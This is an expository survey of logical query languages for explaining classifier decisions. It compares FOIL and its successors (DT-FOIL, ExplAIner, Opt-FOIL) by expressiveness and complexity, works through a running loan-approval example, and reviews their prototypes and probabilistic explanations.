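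A forbidden formula may nevertheless have an equivalent one that fits. The FOIL formula for a relevant feature y looks for an abductive explanation that contains y. It uses AXp, which contains a negated quantifier, so the formula alternates. The preprint replaces it with

Single(y) ∧ Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ ∃w ∃z (wAXp(x,w) ∧ Add(z,y,w) ∧ ¬wAXp(x,z))

where Add(z,y,w) is an atomic formula which means that adding the feature y to z gives w. The new query looks for a weak explanation w that stops being one when y is removed. It doesn't require w to be minimal. If such a w exists, we can shrink it to an abductive explanation. The shrunken explanation must still contain y, because otherwise it would be part of z, and z would be a weak explanation too. For (1,1,1,1), freedom from debt is relevant because (1,⊥,1,1) is a weak explanation and (1,⊥,⊥,1) is not.

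Alternation with a guarded quantifier can also be harmless. "Some feature is necessary for the decision on x" seems to need an existential quantifier over features followed by a universal one over explanations. But we can negate the whole sentence and ask whether every feature of x is missing from some weak explanation:

¬∀y (Single(y) → ∃z (¬(y ⊆ x) ∨ (wAXp(x,z) ∧ ¬(y ⊆ z))))

The part after the first negation follows the three rules, so the whole formula belongs to ExplAIner. It is true for (1,1,1,1), because every weak explanation contains the steady income.

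Other queries cannot be rewritten in ExplAIner unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Some FOIL queries with alternating quantifiers are hard for the second level of that hierarchy, even on decision trees, and an equivalent ExplAIner formula would place such a query in the Boolean hierarchy.

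## How do the logics compare, and for which classifiers do their guarantees hold?

We can compare the logics by what they express and by how much computation their queries need. One logic contains another if every formula of the second has an equivalent in the first, that is, a formula true of the same models and partial instances. The containment is strict if it holds in only one direction. We again measure computation by data complexity, and we state it for a particular class of models because the same query can take polynomial time on decision trees and be NP-hard on formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF).

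One way to prove that a logic cannot express something is to find a change that no formula of the logic can detect, as in the game for minimum explanations. In the ExplAIner preprint, Arenas and colleagues use this method to show that no formula over ≼ alone defines ⊆. Their proof exchanges (⊥,0,0,0) and (0,0,0,⊥) wherever they occur. Both define three features, so every formula over ≼ keeps its truth value. But (⊥,⊥,0,0) ⊆ (⊥,0,0,0) is true and (⊥,⊥,0,0) ⊆ (0,0,0,⊥) is false, so a formula defining ⊆ would have to change its value. FOIL cannot compare sizes, so ⊆ alone does not define ≼ either. The later languages therefore need both orders.

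The other way is to compare computational complexity. If every query in a logic takes polynomial time to evaluate, the logic cannot express an NP-hard query unless P = NP. Such proofs are short, but they depend on unproven assumptions.

### Three languages for decision trees

Between FOIL and ExplAIner, Arenas and colleagues designed three languages for decision trees only. The simplest, DT-FOIL, has the two orders and two predicates about the tree. Each node of a tree corresponds to the partial instance that records the answers on the path from the root to that node. Node(x) is true if x corresponds to a node, and PosLeaf(x) is true if that node is an accepting leaf. The loan tree has nine nodes, so Node holds for nine of the 81 partial instances. PosLeaf holds for two of them, (1,1,⊥,⊥) and (1,0,1,1).

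DT-FOIL allows any quantifiers in formulas over ⊆ and ≼, as ExplAIner does in its atomic layer. All other quantifiers must range over the decision tree's nodes or accepting leaves. The number of cases for each of these quantifiers is at most the number of nodes (999 for a tree with 500 leaves), so every fixed DT-FOIL query takes polynomial time.

DT-FOIL can define AllPos using the leaves of a decision tree. A leaf is consistent with x if some partial instance extends both, and AllPos(x) is true if every leaf consistent with x accepts. For example, the leaves consistent with (1,⊥,1,1) are (1,1,⊥,⊥) and (1,0,1,1). Both accept, so AllPos is true. AllNeg is defined the same way, with leaves that reject, and these two definitions are all that DT-FOIL has to add to write the formula for weak abductive explanations.

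Determinant feature sets need a new formula in DT-FOIL because the FOIL version quantifies over all settings of the features. The new formula is equivalent to checking that every accepting leaf conflicts with every rejecting leaf on some feature in the set. If two such leaves did not conflict on any of these features, some setting of the features would fit both leaves and so would not determine the decision. In the loan tree, the leaves (1,0,1,1) and (1,0,1,0) conflict only on x4, the guarantor feature, so every determinant set must include it. A tree with 500 leaves has at most 250 × 250 = 62,500 pairs to check.

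DT-FOIL cannot express minimum abductive explanations unless P = NP. Barceló and colleagues showed that checking whether an explanation is minimum is coNP-complete on decision trees, whereas any DT-FOIL formula can be evaluated in polynomial time. FOIL cannot express them either, because it cannot compare the sizes of partial instances. DT-FOIL can compare sizes, but its quantifiers range only over the tree's nodes, not over all partial instances as FOIL's do.

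Q-DT-FOIL adds the missing search by allowing a block of unrestricted quantifiers, all existential or all universal, in front of a DT-FOIL formula. It also allows the resulting formulas to be combined with "and", "or" and "not". The usual formula for minimum explanations has this form. As with ExplAIner, a fixed number of NP oracle calls is enough to check an answer to a fixed query.

OPT-DT-FOIL adds minimisation instead. A query has the form min[φ, ρ], where the DT-FOIL formula φ describes the candidates and the atomic formula ρ defines a strict partial order, such as ⊂ or ≺. The answer is a candidate with no smaller candidate. To compute one, a program finds any candidate, uses the NP oracle to look for a smaller one, and repeats until there is none. Arenas and colleagues prove that polynomially many oracle calls are enough.

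### What the 2026 design changed

ExplAIner takes AllPos and AllNeg as basic predicates instead of defining them through leaves, and its guarded quantifiers range over single features instead of nodes. Its formulas therefore don't depend on a tree structure, so the same query works for a circuit or a perceptron. Opt-FOIL applies the min operator to formulas of ExplAIner's quantified layer. If AllPos and AllNeg take polynomial time, polynomially many NP oracle calls are again enough to compute an answer.

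The change also means that a query's truth depends only on the model's decisions. Suppose the bank replaces its loan tree with one that tests x2 first but decides every application the same way. Node is true of (⊥,1,⊥,⊥) in the new tree and false in the old one. DT-FOIL can therefore distinguish the two trees, while every ExplAIner formula has the same value on both. Ignoring the difference is an advantage for explaining decisions, since the replacement affects no applicant. It also means that ExplAIner cannot express every DT-FOIL query, even on decision trees. DT-FOIL cannot express every ExplAIner query either, unless P = NP, because ExplAIner can express minimum explanations.

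Opt-FOIL also allows conditions on the candidates that themselves require a search. Suppose the rejected applicant (0,0,1,1) asks for the nearest accepted applicant whose acceptance two features are enough to explain. The applicant (1,0,1,1) is only one flip away, but the only abductive explanation for that acceptance has three features. The answer is (1,1,1,1), two flips away. In Opt-FOIL, the condition on a candidate x is

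∃y (Full(x) ∧ AllPos(x) ∧ wAXp(x,y) ∧ y ≼ u)

where u is any partial instance with two defined features. Deciding whether a small explanation exists is NP-complete on decision trees, so no DT-FOIL formula can replace this condition unless P = NP.

For determinant feature sets, ExplAIner gives up a shortcut. They do not appear among the preprint's example queries, although ExplAIner can express them:

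DFS(x) := ¬∃y (SUF(x,y) ∧ ¬AllPos(y) ∧ ¬AllNeg(y))

The quantifier ranges over all settings of the features in x, so the general evaluation method needs a SAT solver, whereas DT-FOIL only compares pairs of leaves. The syntax can also express minimal determinant sets. Adding features to a determinant set always gives another determinant set, so to establish minimality we only have to check that removing any single feature leaves some decision undetermined. A guarded quantifier can range over the features one by one.

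The table compares the languages. "Cheap checks" means that AllPos and AllNeg take polynomial time. In the rows from DT-FOIL down, the quantifier rules apply outside the atomic formulas.

| Logic | Basic predicates | Quantifier rule | Minimum explanations? | Checking an answer | Computing an answer | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL | Pos, ⊆ | Unrestricted | No | Every level of the polynomial hierarchy | Can exceed Pᴺᴾ | Any that run in polynomial time |
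| FOIL with ≼ | Pos, ⊆, ≼ | Unrestricted | Yes | Every level of the polynomial hierarchy | Can exceed Pᴺᴾ | Any that run in polynomial time |
| DT-FOIL | ⊆, ≼, Node, PosLeaf | Nodes and accepting leaves | No, unless P = NP | P | Pᴺᴾ | Decision trees |
| Q-DT-FOIL | ⊆, ≼, Node, PosLeaf | Adds blocks of one kind of unrestricted quantifier | Yes | Boolean hierarchy | Can exceed Pᴺᴾ | Decision trees |
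| OPT-DT-FOIL | ⊆, ≼, Node, PosLeaf | DT-FOIL with minimisation | Yes | coNP | Pᴺᴾ | Decision trees |
| Quantified layer | ⊆, ≼, AllPos, AllNeg | ∃, and ∀ over single features | No, unless NP = coNP | NP | Pᴺᴾ | Those with cheap checks |
| ExplAIner | ⊆, ≼, AllPos, AllNeg | "And", "or" and "not" of quantified formulas | Yes | Boolean hierarchy | Can exceed Pᴺᴾ | Those with cheap checks |
| Opt-FOIL | ⊆, ≼, AllPos, AllNeg | Quantified layer with minimisation | Yes | Two NP oracle calls | Pᴺᴾ | Those with cheap checks |

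The entries "can exceed Pᴺᴾ" assume that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse.

### Which logics contain which

FOIL with ≼ strictly contains FOIL unconditionally, because the game argument shows that no FOIL formula expresses minimum explanations. Arenas and colleagues prove the other strict containments assuming that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse: OPT-DT-FOIL strictly contains DT-FOIL, Q-DT-FOIL strictly contains OPT-DT-FOIL, ExplAIner strictly contains Opt-FOIL, and FOIL with ≼ strictly contains ExplAIner. P ≠ NP is enough for the first of these, since minimum explanations separate OPT-DT-FOIL from DT-FOIL.

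Under this assumption, FOIL without ≼ and ExplAIner are incomparable, because only ExplAIner can express minimum explanations and only FOIL can express queries at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

The containments are easy to see. The query min[φ, ρ] is equivalent to φ(x) ∧ ¬∃y (φ(y) ∧ ρ(y,x)), which is an ExplAIner formula if φ belongs to the quantified layer. We can turn an ordinary formula φ into a minimisation query by using an order in which nothing is smaller than anything else, so every candidate is minimal.

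To show that ExplAIner can do more than Opt-FOIL, Arenas and colleagues use a query whose answers are easy to check with an NP oracle but hard to find:

SUF(x,y) ∧ ¬∃w (SUF(w,z) ∧ x ⊆ w ∧ AllNeg(w))

The parameters y and z only name sets of features. With y = (1,⊥,⊥,⊥) and z = (1,1,⊥,⊥), an answer to the query fixes a value of x1 such that, for either value of x2, some choice of x3 and x4 leads to acceptance. In the loan model, x = (1,⊥,⊥,⊥) is an answer because any choice works if the applicant owns a home, and having a guarantor and no debts works if she does not.

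Checking a given x takes one oracle call to search for a w that makes the answer fail. Deciding whether any such x exists is Σ₂ᵖ-hard on decision trees. The proof uses a selector tree like the one for 3-SAT, but each selector leads to one term of a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), and the tree rejects if all selectors are 1. With the selectors undefined, AllNeg is false exactly when some term is true. The query therefore has an answer exactly when some setting of one group of variables makes the formula true for every setting of another group. Deciding whether such a setting exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. If there were an equivalent Opt-FOIL query with x as its output, an answer could be found in Pᴺᴾ, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

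Unlike this proof, the following argument does not depend on which variable is the output. We can check an answer to any Opt-FOIL query with two NP oracle calls, one to test that it is a candidate and one to look for a smaller candidate. ExplAIner queries reach every level of the Boolean hierarchy. If Opt-FOIL could express them all, the Boolean hierarchy would collapse to its second level, which is known to imply that the polynomial hierarchy collapses too.

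### Classifiers with cheap checks

The procedures in the previous section show that decision trees and d-DNNF circuits meet ExplAIner's condition on AllPos and AllNeg. The walk down a tree also works on free binary decision diagrams, including ordered ones, if the program marks visited nodes.

For formulas in CNF, AllPos is much easier to check than AllNeg. In this form, the loan model is x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3) ∧ (x2 ∨ x4). AllPos is true if every clause is true whatever values the undefined features take, so a program can check the clauses one at a time. The partial instance (1,1,⊥,⊥) makes all three clauses true, while (1,⊥,1,⊥) leaves the last one undetermined. AllNeg is true if no completion satisfies all the clauses, and testing this is coNP-complete.

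Two restrictions on the clauses make AllNeg easy. In 2CNF, each clause has at most two literals, where a literal is a feature or its negation. A clause "a or b" means that b must be true if a is false, and a program can find any contradiction in polynomial time by following these implications. The loan formula is in 2CNF. In a Horn formula, each clause has at most one unnegated feature. A program can fill in the defined values, set all other features to 0, and change one to 1 only when a clause forces it to. If some clause still fails, no completion satisfies the formula. The loan formula is not Horn, but it becomes Horn if the bank instead records the absence of a home, the presence of debts and the absence of a guarantor.

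The complexities are reversed for DNF formulas, such as the loan model written as (x1 ∧ x2) ∨ (x1 ∧ x3 ∧ x4). AllNeg is easy to decide, because it only requires checking that each term contains a literal that the defined features make false. AllPos is coNP-complete.

A useful part of ExplAIner keeps its guarantee even when only one of AllPos and AllNeg can be checked efficiently. Arenas and colleagues note that queries without AllNeg stay in the Boolean hierarchy on CNF formulas, as do queries without AllPos on DNF formulas. With a CNF model, the bank could therefore look for minimum explanations of acceptances, which need only AllPos, but the guarantee would not cover explanations of rejections. With a DNF model, the reverse holds.

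ExplAIner can also express the minimum change required and the maximum change allowed, because the nearer of two instances to x has more feature values in common with x, and ≼ can compare these common parts. Both queries apply AllPos only to full instances, where it is true exactly when the model accepts the instance. Running the model once is enough to evaluate it, so these two queries do not need both checks, and their bounds hold for every model that runs in polynomial time.

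#### Perceptrons

Perceptrons also meet the condition, although they are not among the preprint's examples. AllPos is the special case of PartialAllPos in which every undefined feature is open, so we can decide it using the same sum, which is the lowest total any completion can have. For AllNeg, we add the positive weights of the undefined features instead of the negative ones to get the highest total, then check that it is below the threshold.

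The loan model has weights 3, 2, 1 and 1 and threshold 5. The lowest total for (1,1,⊥,⊥) is 5, so AllPos is true. The highest total for (0,⊥,⊥,⊥) is 4, so AllNeg is true. The totals for (1,⊥,1,⊥) range from 4 to 7, so neither is true.

The same sums give a quick way to find a minimum explanation. For an accepted applicant, fixing a feature raises the lowest total by the size of its weight if its value favours acceptance, and by nothing otherwise. We can fix the features with the largest gains first until the lowest total reaches the threshold. For (1,1,1,1), fixing the income adds 3 and fixing the home adds 2, which is enough to reach it. For a rejected applicant, we lower the highest total in the same way.

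However, ExplAIner can also express the query from Arenas and colleagues' FOIL paper that asks whether a model makes any biased decision:

∃x ∃y (Full(x) ∧ Full(y) ∧ Match(x,y,u,v) ∧ AllPos(x) ∧ AllNeg(y))

This formula belongs to the quantified layer, because Match uses only ⊆. Evaluating it on perceptrons is NP-hard, by the earlier reduction from subset sum. The general NP bound for the quantified layer is therefore tight for perceptrons as well as for decision trees.

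#### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the closest stored example. It also meets the condition if it measures closeness by Hamming distance. To test AllPos, a program copies each rejected example's values into the undefined features and runs the classifier on the result. If the classifier accepts every time, AllPos is true.

Suppose some completion is closer to a rejected example r than to any accepted one. Changing an undefined feature to match r brings the completion one step closer to r and at most one step closer to any other example. After these changes, r is still closer than every accepted example, so the classifier still rejects. If a rejected completion exists, we can therefore find one by copying each rejected example's values into the undefined features in turn. Testing AllNeg works the same way with accepted examples, and neither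 argument depends on how the classifier breaks ties.

For example, suppose the only stored applicants are (1,1,1,1), who was accepted, and (0,0,0,0), who was rejected. Filling in the undefined feature of the partial instance (1,1,1,⊥) with the rejected applicant's value gives (1,1,1,0), which is still closer to the accepted applicant, so AllPos is true. The argument fails when the classifier takes a majority vote of three neighbours. To be rejected, a completion may have to be close to two rejected examples that disagree on the undefined features, and it cannot copy both.

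### When the checks are hard

A random forest is a collection of decision trees that decide by majority vote. AllPos and AllNeg are easy to check on a single tree but coNP-complete to check on a forest. The hardness proof starts from a CNF formula with m clauses of three literals each and turns each clause into a small tree that accepts exactly when the clause is true. Adding m − 1 trees that always reject gives 2m − 1 trees, so a majority accepts only if all m clause trees do. The forest accepts exactly when the formula is true, so AllNeg(⊥,…,⊥) holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Swapping the accepting and rejecting leaves proves the same for AllPos. The same construction turns the loan model into a forest of five trees, one each for x1, x2 ∨ x3 and x2 ∨ x4, and two that always reject.

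Multilayer perceptrons can encode CNF formulas in a similar way, with one unit per clause and an output unit that accepts only if all the clause units are active. Both checks are therefore coNP-complete on these networks too.

The structure of ExplAIner still limits the complexity of evaluation. For any model that runs in polynomial time, checking AllPos or AllNeg is in coNP, because one completion with the wrong decision disproves it. To evaluate a formula of the quantified layer, a nondeterministic program can guess the witnesses for the existential quantifiers, as before, then go through the polynomially many cases and use an NP oracle to check each AllPos and AllNeg. Evaluating every formula of this layer is therefore in Σ₂ᵖ instead of NP.

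An ExplAIner query combines a fixed number of such formulas, so evaluating it on forests and neural networks is in the Boolean hierarchy built on Σ₂ᵖ rather than NP. Computing an answer to an Opt-FOIL query on these models takes polynomially many calls to a Σ₂ᵖ oracle. The number of calls stays polynomial because it depends on the order ρ and the number of features, not on the kind of model.

The Σ₂ᵖ bound is the best possible for neural networks, because the quantified layer can express the question whether at most k features fix the decision, which is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for multilayer perceptrons:

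∃y (wAXp(x,y) ∧ y ≼ u)

where u has k defined features.

Many common questions are easier. For a forest or a network with n features, the procedure that drops features one at a time finds a subset-minimal explanation with about n SAT calls, one per feature. An image of 784 pixels needs about 784 calls, though each may be slow. Checking whether flipping at most k features can change the decision takes only one call.

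### Does complexity measure interpretability?

Barceló and colleagues compared classes of models on three questions. One of them, whether a given part of the input fixes the decision, amounts to the two checks that ExplAIner requires. If that question is easy to answer for a class of models, there is a guaranteed bound on the difficulty of every ExplAIner query, including queries that nobody has studied yet. Results on single questions are still needed because the general bound can greatly overestimate their difficulty. For example, it allows finding a small explanation to be NP-hard for both trees and perceptrons, but for perceptrons a simple sum is enough.

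Arenas and colleagues argue in the DT-FOIL paper that studying a whole language shows more generally how interpretable a class of models is, because the result does not depend on a few chosen questions. ExplAIner supports this argument better than full FOIL does, because its condition on the two checks separates trees, d-DNNF circuits and perceptrons from forests and multilayer perceptrons.

But the separation is based on computation, and it can differ greatly from what people find understandable. A lookup table, for example, lists the decision for each of the 2ⁿ instances. There are 3ⁿ partial instances, which is less than the number of rows raised to the power 1.6, so a program can go through all of them in time polynomial in the size of the table. Every fixed FOIL query therefore takes polynomial time, and by this standard lookup tables are more interpretable than decision trees. Yet with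 30 features, the table has more than a billion rows, and nobody could understand the model by reading it.

The example works because data complexity measures computation time relative to the size of the model, so a long computation can count as fast if the model is very large. The measure also doesn't account for the size of the answer, so a program may quickly find a minimum explanation with 300 features, which no applicant could use. Low complexity shows that a program can answer certain questions about a model with a guarantee and in a manageable amount of time. Experiments with people are needed to test whether they understand the answers or the model.

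## Have these languages been implemented and tested?

Two prototypes exist, each covering only part of its language. The first, from 2021, evaluates FOIL queries that use only one kind of quantifier. The second translates queries in the languages for decision trees into formulas for a SAT solver.

### A readable syntax for FOIL

The core of the 2021 prototype is a C++ program in which Arenas and colleagues implemented their polynomial-time algorithm for existential and universal queries. It reads queries as plain text, with P for Pos, <= for ⊆ and a question mark for ⊥. For the loan model, the query

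`Exists x, P(x) ^ ((?,0,?,?) <= x)`

asks whether anybody without a home gets the loan. The answer is yes, because of (1,0,1,1). To check the program, Arenas and colleagues compared its answers on random queries and models with those of a much simpler program that tries every combination of partial instances.

Writing out such tuples is impractical with hundreds of features. The prototype therefore also has a more readable language with named features and classes, which it compiles into FOIL, and it can import decision trees from scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning. Arenas and colleagues tried it on a public dataset about school students, with trees that predict whether a student's final grades will be good. For example, the query

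`exists student, student.alcoholWeek > 3 and goodFinalGrade(student)`

asks whether the tree predicts good grades for any student who drinks heavily during the week.

The system answers only yes or no. It doesn't show which student makes a query true, although Arenas and colleagues say this would be easy to add. A user can therefore check a given explanation but can't ask the system to find one. The readable language also has no counterpart of x ⊆ y for two variables, so a user must list features one by one to compare two students. A query about bias would have to list every unprotected feature.

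### Turning ages into yes/no features

FOIL allows only yes/no features, but a scikit-learn decision tree may test whether a student's age is at most 16 or at most 24. Such a tree cannot distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, while a query about students aged 18 or under does. The conversion to yes/no features therefore has to use the thresholds of both the tree and the query. In this example, the thresholds 16, 18 and 24 divide age into four intervals.

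The prototype uses one yes/no feature per threshold, and the first feature that equals 1 indicates the interval. If none equals 1, the age is in the last interval. (The main text of the FOIL paper mentions four features for this example, but the rule in its appendix gives three.)

| Age | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 16 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Over 16, at most 18 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
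| Over 18, at most 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Over 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every combination of values represents an interval, so a query cannot return yes because of a meaningless combination. The condition "at most 18" means that the first two features are not both 0, which in FOIL is ¬((0,0,⊥,…) ⊆ x). In the appendix the inclusion is reversed, which would make the condition true of every full instance.

The tree needs converting too. Its test "at most 24" becomes "at least one of the three features is 1". A tree would need a separate copy of everything below this test for each of the three ways to pass it (1, 01 or 001). Ten such tests in a row, each on a different numerical feature, could produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 copies. The prototype avoids this exponential growth by merging the three branches, which gives a decision diagram in which each test takes at most as many nodes as its feature has thresholds.

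The diagram can test the same yes/no feature twice on one path, which normally makes it hard to tell whether any input reaches a given leaf. Suppose the tree first tests "at most 24" and then "at most 16". One path passes the first test with feature values 0, 0, 1 and the second with the first feature equal to 1. No student can follow this path, since the first feature would have to be both 0 and 1. But a 15-year-old, whose first feature is 1 throughout, also passes both tests and reaches the same place. In general, each path through the diagram corresponds to a path in the original tree, whose thresholds are consistent, so the search for an accepting leaf still works.

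The encoding would cause problems in a language that counts features. It takes three features to say that a student is over 24, but only one to say that she is at most 16. Flipping the first feature alone also turns a student over 24 into one who is at most 16. The smallest explanation or change in these features might therefore not be the smallest in any sense that matters to the user. The later prototype counts features but accepts only yes/no ones, and Arenas and colleagues leave numerical features to future work.

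### How fast the FOIL prototype runs

For the main speed test, Arenas and colleagues trained 24 decision trees with 100, 500 or 1,000 leaves on random data with 10 to 350 features. They generated 60 random queries with one to four variables and ran each query five times on each tree. The average time was 0.213 seconds (standard deviation 0.169), and no query took more than 2.5 seconds. The number of features affected the time more than the size of the tree or the query did. They used a small computer with a dual-core Celeron processor and 2 GB of memory.

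The trees were large enough to be realistic. Arenas and colleagues cite evidence that the best decision trees for standard datasets rarely have more than 1,000 nodes, and a tree with 1,000 leaves has 1,999 nodes. But the training labels were random, so the trees had no real pattern to learn.

The random queries may also be easier than queries people would write. Many of their conditions compare a variable with a random partial instance. If 0, 1 and ⊥ are equally likely, two such partial instances with ten features contradict each other about 92% of the time, and with hundreds of features they almost always do. A query that requires x to extend both is then trivially false, and the program can stop early.

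The second test used more natural queries. Arenas and colleagues wrote 20 queries by hand and ran them on trees with up to 400 leaves trained on the student data. Each query took less than a second, which suggests that the prototype is fast enough for simple questions about trees of ordinary size. Neither test included the queries that are hard in theory, such as the search for a stable acceptance, because these need both kinds of quantifier or a search over partial instances that satisfy AllPos.

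### Turning a query into a SAT problem

The second prototype, which Arenas and colleagues describe in the DT-FOIL paper, can search for explanations. It translates queries in Q-DT-FOIL and OPT-DT-FOIL into formulas in conjunctive normal form and passes these to a SAT solver.

Suppose the program is searching for a weak abductive explanation y for the loan applicant (1,1,1,1). It represents y with 12 propositional variables, three for each feature, one for each possible value (0, 1 or undefined). Consistency clauses ensure that each feature gets one of these values.

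The program encodes AllPos(y) as clauses, using one variable for each of the decision tree's nine nodes to mean "some completion of y reaches this node". The root's variable must be true, and the variables of rejecting leaves must be false. If a node's variable is true, the variable of its child on the 0 branch must be true unless y sets the tested feature to 1, and the variable of its child on the 1 branch must be true unless y sets the feature to 0. Suppose the solver has set x1 and x3 to 1 and left x2 undefined. The clauses then force the variable of the node that tests x4 to be true. That node's 0 branch leads to a rejecting leaf, so the solver must set x4 to 1, which gives the explanation (1,⊥,1,1).

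To compare sizes, the program adds a counter that goes through the features and keeps a running total of the defined ones. The number of extra variables and clauses grows with the square of the number of features and is on the order of 600,000 for an image with 784 pixels.

To handle negation, the program gives each basic condition, such as AllPos(y), its own variable, so that "not" has to reverse only that variable. It does not negate the consistency clauses. If it did, the solver could make "not AllPos(y)" true by giving some feature of y no value at all, not even ⊥.

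A simplifier first removes double negations and evaluates conditions that contain no variables, much as a database system rewrites a query before running it. If the query uses the min operator, the program then calls the solver repeatedly, looking for a smaller candidate each time. For example, if the user wants a minimum explanation for (1,1,1,1), the solver might return the whole instance first, then (1,⊥,1,1) and then (1,1,⊥,⊥). A fourth call would find nothing smaller, so (1,1,⊥,⊥) is the answer.

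The program is written in Go and uses the standard file format for SAT problems, so users can choose their own solver. But they have to write their queries into the source code and recompile it. In this respect it is harder to use than the 2021 prototype, which reads queries from a text file.

### Random trees and handwritten digits

Arenas and colleagues measured the running times on trees trained on random data, averaging each result over 8 instances and 24 datasets. They plot the times for several queries and describe them as on the order of seconds for trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. They don't name the solver or the computer, so these times are hard to compare with other results.

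The time needed for subset-minimal abductive explanations and minimal determinant feature sets depended strongly on the size of the tree, while the time for the maximum change allowed seemed to depend only on the number of features. Arenas and colleagues attribute the difference to the encodings, and the encoding for AllPos does need a variable for every node.

They report no comparison with algorithms designed for a single kind of explanation. Such a comparison would show how much time a user loses by choosing a general language. It would be especially useful for subset-minimal explanations, because dropping features one at a time finds them on a tree without a SAT solver.

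The other test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arenas and colleagues turned each of the 784 pixels into a yes/no feature by comparing its grey value, on a scale from 0 to 255, with 70. They trained each tree to recognise one digit, treating the other nine as a single class. They acknowledge that decision trees are not a natural choice for images, but they chose MNIST because it has many features and readers can see the explanations as pictures.

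The four published examples come from trees with 500 leaves. Earlier sections described the one-pixel change to a 3, the inverted 8 that keeps its classification, and the central pixels for the digit 1. The fourth is a minimum abductive explanation for an image of a 1. It consists of some white pixels in a slanted vertical stripe and some black pixels around it. Arenas and colleagues suggest that the tree has learned to detect such a stripe. But the explanation concerns only one image, and the tree may recognise other 1s by different pixels.

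The inverted 8 can also be interpreted in more than one way, because the caption doesn't specify which digit the tree was trained to recognise. If it was trained to recognise 8s, it still classifies the inverted image as an 8, which is a striking failure. If it was trained on another digit, it classifies both images as "not this digit", which is much less surprising.

### What the software does not cover

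The SAT-based prototype handles every query discussed in the DT-FOIL paper, but not every query the paper's languages allow, because quantifiers in the atomic formulas can range over all 3ⁿ partial instances, too many for the program to list. The general algorithm for atomic formulas runs in polynomial time, but its constant factor is too large for practical use, and Arenas and colleagues know of no efficient way to translate all such formulas into clauses.

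They therefore wrote separate encodings for the most common conditions, such as Full, ⊆, ≼ and the comparison of Hamming distances. A user who invents a new order for ranking explanations may have to design an encoding for it first. The program comes with 2,696 automated tests, some of which check the encodings against small handmade trees.

The 2026 preprint reports no implementation of ExplAIner or Opt-FOIL. Arenas and colleagues list only new languages and theorems as contributions, and neither their outline nor their conclusion mentions software or experiments. They leave query optimisation to future work, including the reuse of AllPos and AllNeg checks that several parts of a query share.

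An implementation for decision trees could probably reuse much of the existing program, since it already encodes ≼, AllPos and AllNeg. Circuits in d-DNNF would need more work. Checking AllPos for a given partial instance is easy for these circuits, because a program can count the accepted completions. But when the solver has to find the partial instance, the formula must encode the count. With many features, this means encoding the multiplication of very large numbers, which SAT solvers often handle badly.

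### Can people write these queries correctly?

Arenas and colleagues present the FOIL prototype as evidence that the language can be used in practice, but the evidence consists of running times and example queries. One of the examples shows how easily a query can go wrong:

`for every student, student.male = true implies goodFinalGrade(student)`

According to the paper, this tests whether being male is enough for the model to predict good grades. But "every student" includes partial instances, such as the one that defines only the student's gender, as male. That instance satisfies the condition but cannot satisfy goodFinalGrade, which is true only of full instances. So under the paper's own definitions, the answer is no for any model with at least one other feature.

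The same mistake is possible with the loan model. A user might ask whether every applicant with a steady income and a home is accepted. The correct answer is yes, but the system would answer no unless the user adds full(applicant) to the condition, because (1,1,⊥,⊥) is not a full instance. Arenas and colleagues introduced full() for existential queries about rejections, where they noticed the same problem.

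A user who has never heard of partial instances would mistake the wrong answer for a fact about the model. Speed tests cannot detect such errors, but an experiment in which people translate questions into queries could measure how often people make them.

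## What do these logics leave out, and what do other formalisms offer?

In FOIL and ExplAIner, a user can ask whether the model accepts all, some or none of a partial instance's completions, but not how many. For example, (1,⊥,⊥,⊥) records only that the applicant has a steady income. The model accepts five of its eight completions: the four in which the applicant owns a home, and (1,0,1,1). It accepts four of the eight completions of (⊥,1,⊥,⊥), which records only that the applicant owns a home. AllPos and AllNeg are false for both partial instances, so they don't show that an income helps more than a home does.

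### Explanations that hold for most completions

A probabilistic explanation is a part of the instance for which at least a fraction δ of the completions receive the same decision as the instance. With δ = 0.6, income alone explains the acceptance of (1,1,1,1), because 5/8 (0.625) of the completions that keep this income are accepted. With δ = 0.95, the relaxation does not help because the loan model is too small. Among the parts that do not guarantee acceptance, (1,⊥,1,⊥) and (1,⊥,⊥,1) have the highest fraction of accepted completions, at only 3/4.

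In larger models the difference can be great. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a perceptron with 1,000 features and a threshold of 1,250. One feature has weight 1,000 and the rest have weight 1. If every feature equals 1, an abductive explanation needs the feature with weight 1,000 and 250 others. But fixing that feature alone preserves the classification in more than 99.9999% of completions, because about 500 of the other features equal 1 in a typical completion.

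FOIL probably cannot express such explanations, even with the level order. Any fixed query can be evaluated within one level of the polynomial hierarchy on models that run in polynomial time. If a query could test whether a model accepts at least half of the completions, the hierarchy would collapse, because by Toda's theorem a program that could run this test in one step could solve every problem in the hierarchy in polynomial time.

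One remedy is to add a predicate, say MostPos(x), meaning "the model accepts at least 95% of the completions of x". For decision trees and d-DNNF circuits, a program can count the accepted completions in polynomial time. The proof that the quantified layer is in NP requires only that the basic predicates be computable in polynomial time, so this bound would still hold with MostPos added, as would the bounds for ExplAIner and Opt-FOIL.

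Counting is easy on decision trees, but finding even a subset-minimal probabilistic explanation is intractable in general. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* identifies two exceptions. If, for every node, only a bounded number of features occur both below it and elsewhere in the tree, polynomial-time algorithms find minimum and subset-minimal explanations. If the tree is monotonic, a polynomial-time algorithm finds subset-minimal ones.

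The loan tree is monotonic, so we can explain the rejection of applicant (1,0,1,0) with δ = 0.75 by dropping features one at a time. We first drop her income and her freedom from debt. Both favour acceptance, so dropping them can only raise the share of rejections. The model rejects all completions of the result, (⊥,0,⊥,0). Dropping the lack of a home leaves (⊥,⊥,⊥,0), with 6 of 8 completions rejected, which is exactly 75%. Dropping the lack of a guarantor as well would give 11 of 16, which is too few. Having no guarantor is therefore a subset-minimal explanation. For trees outside the two exceptions, the paper encodes the problem, including the arithmetic, for a SAT solver and reports that this works on practical instances.

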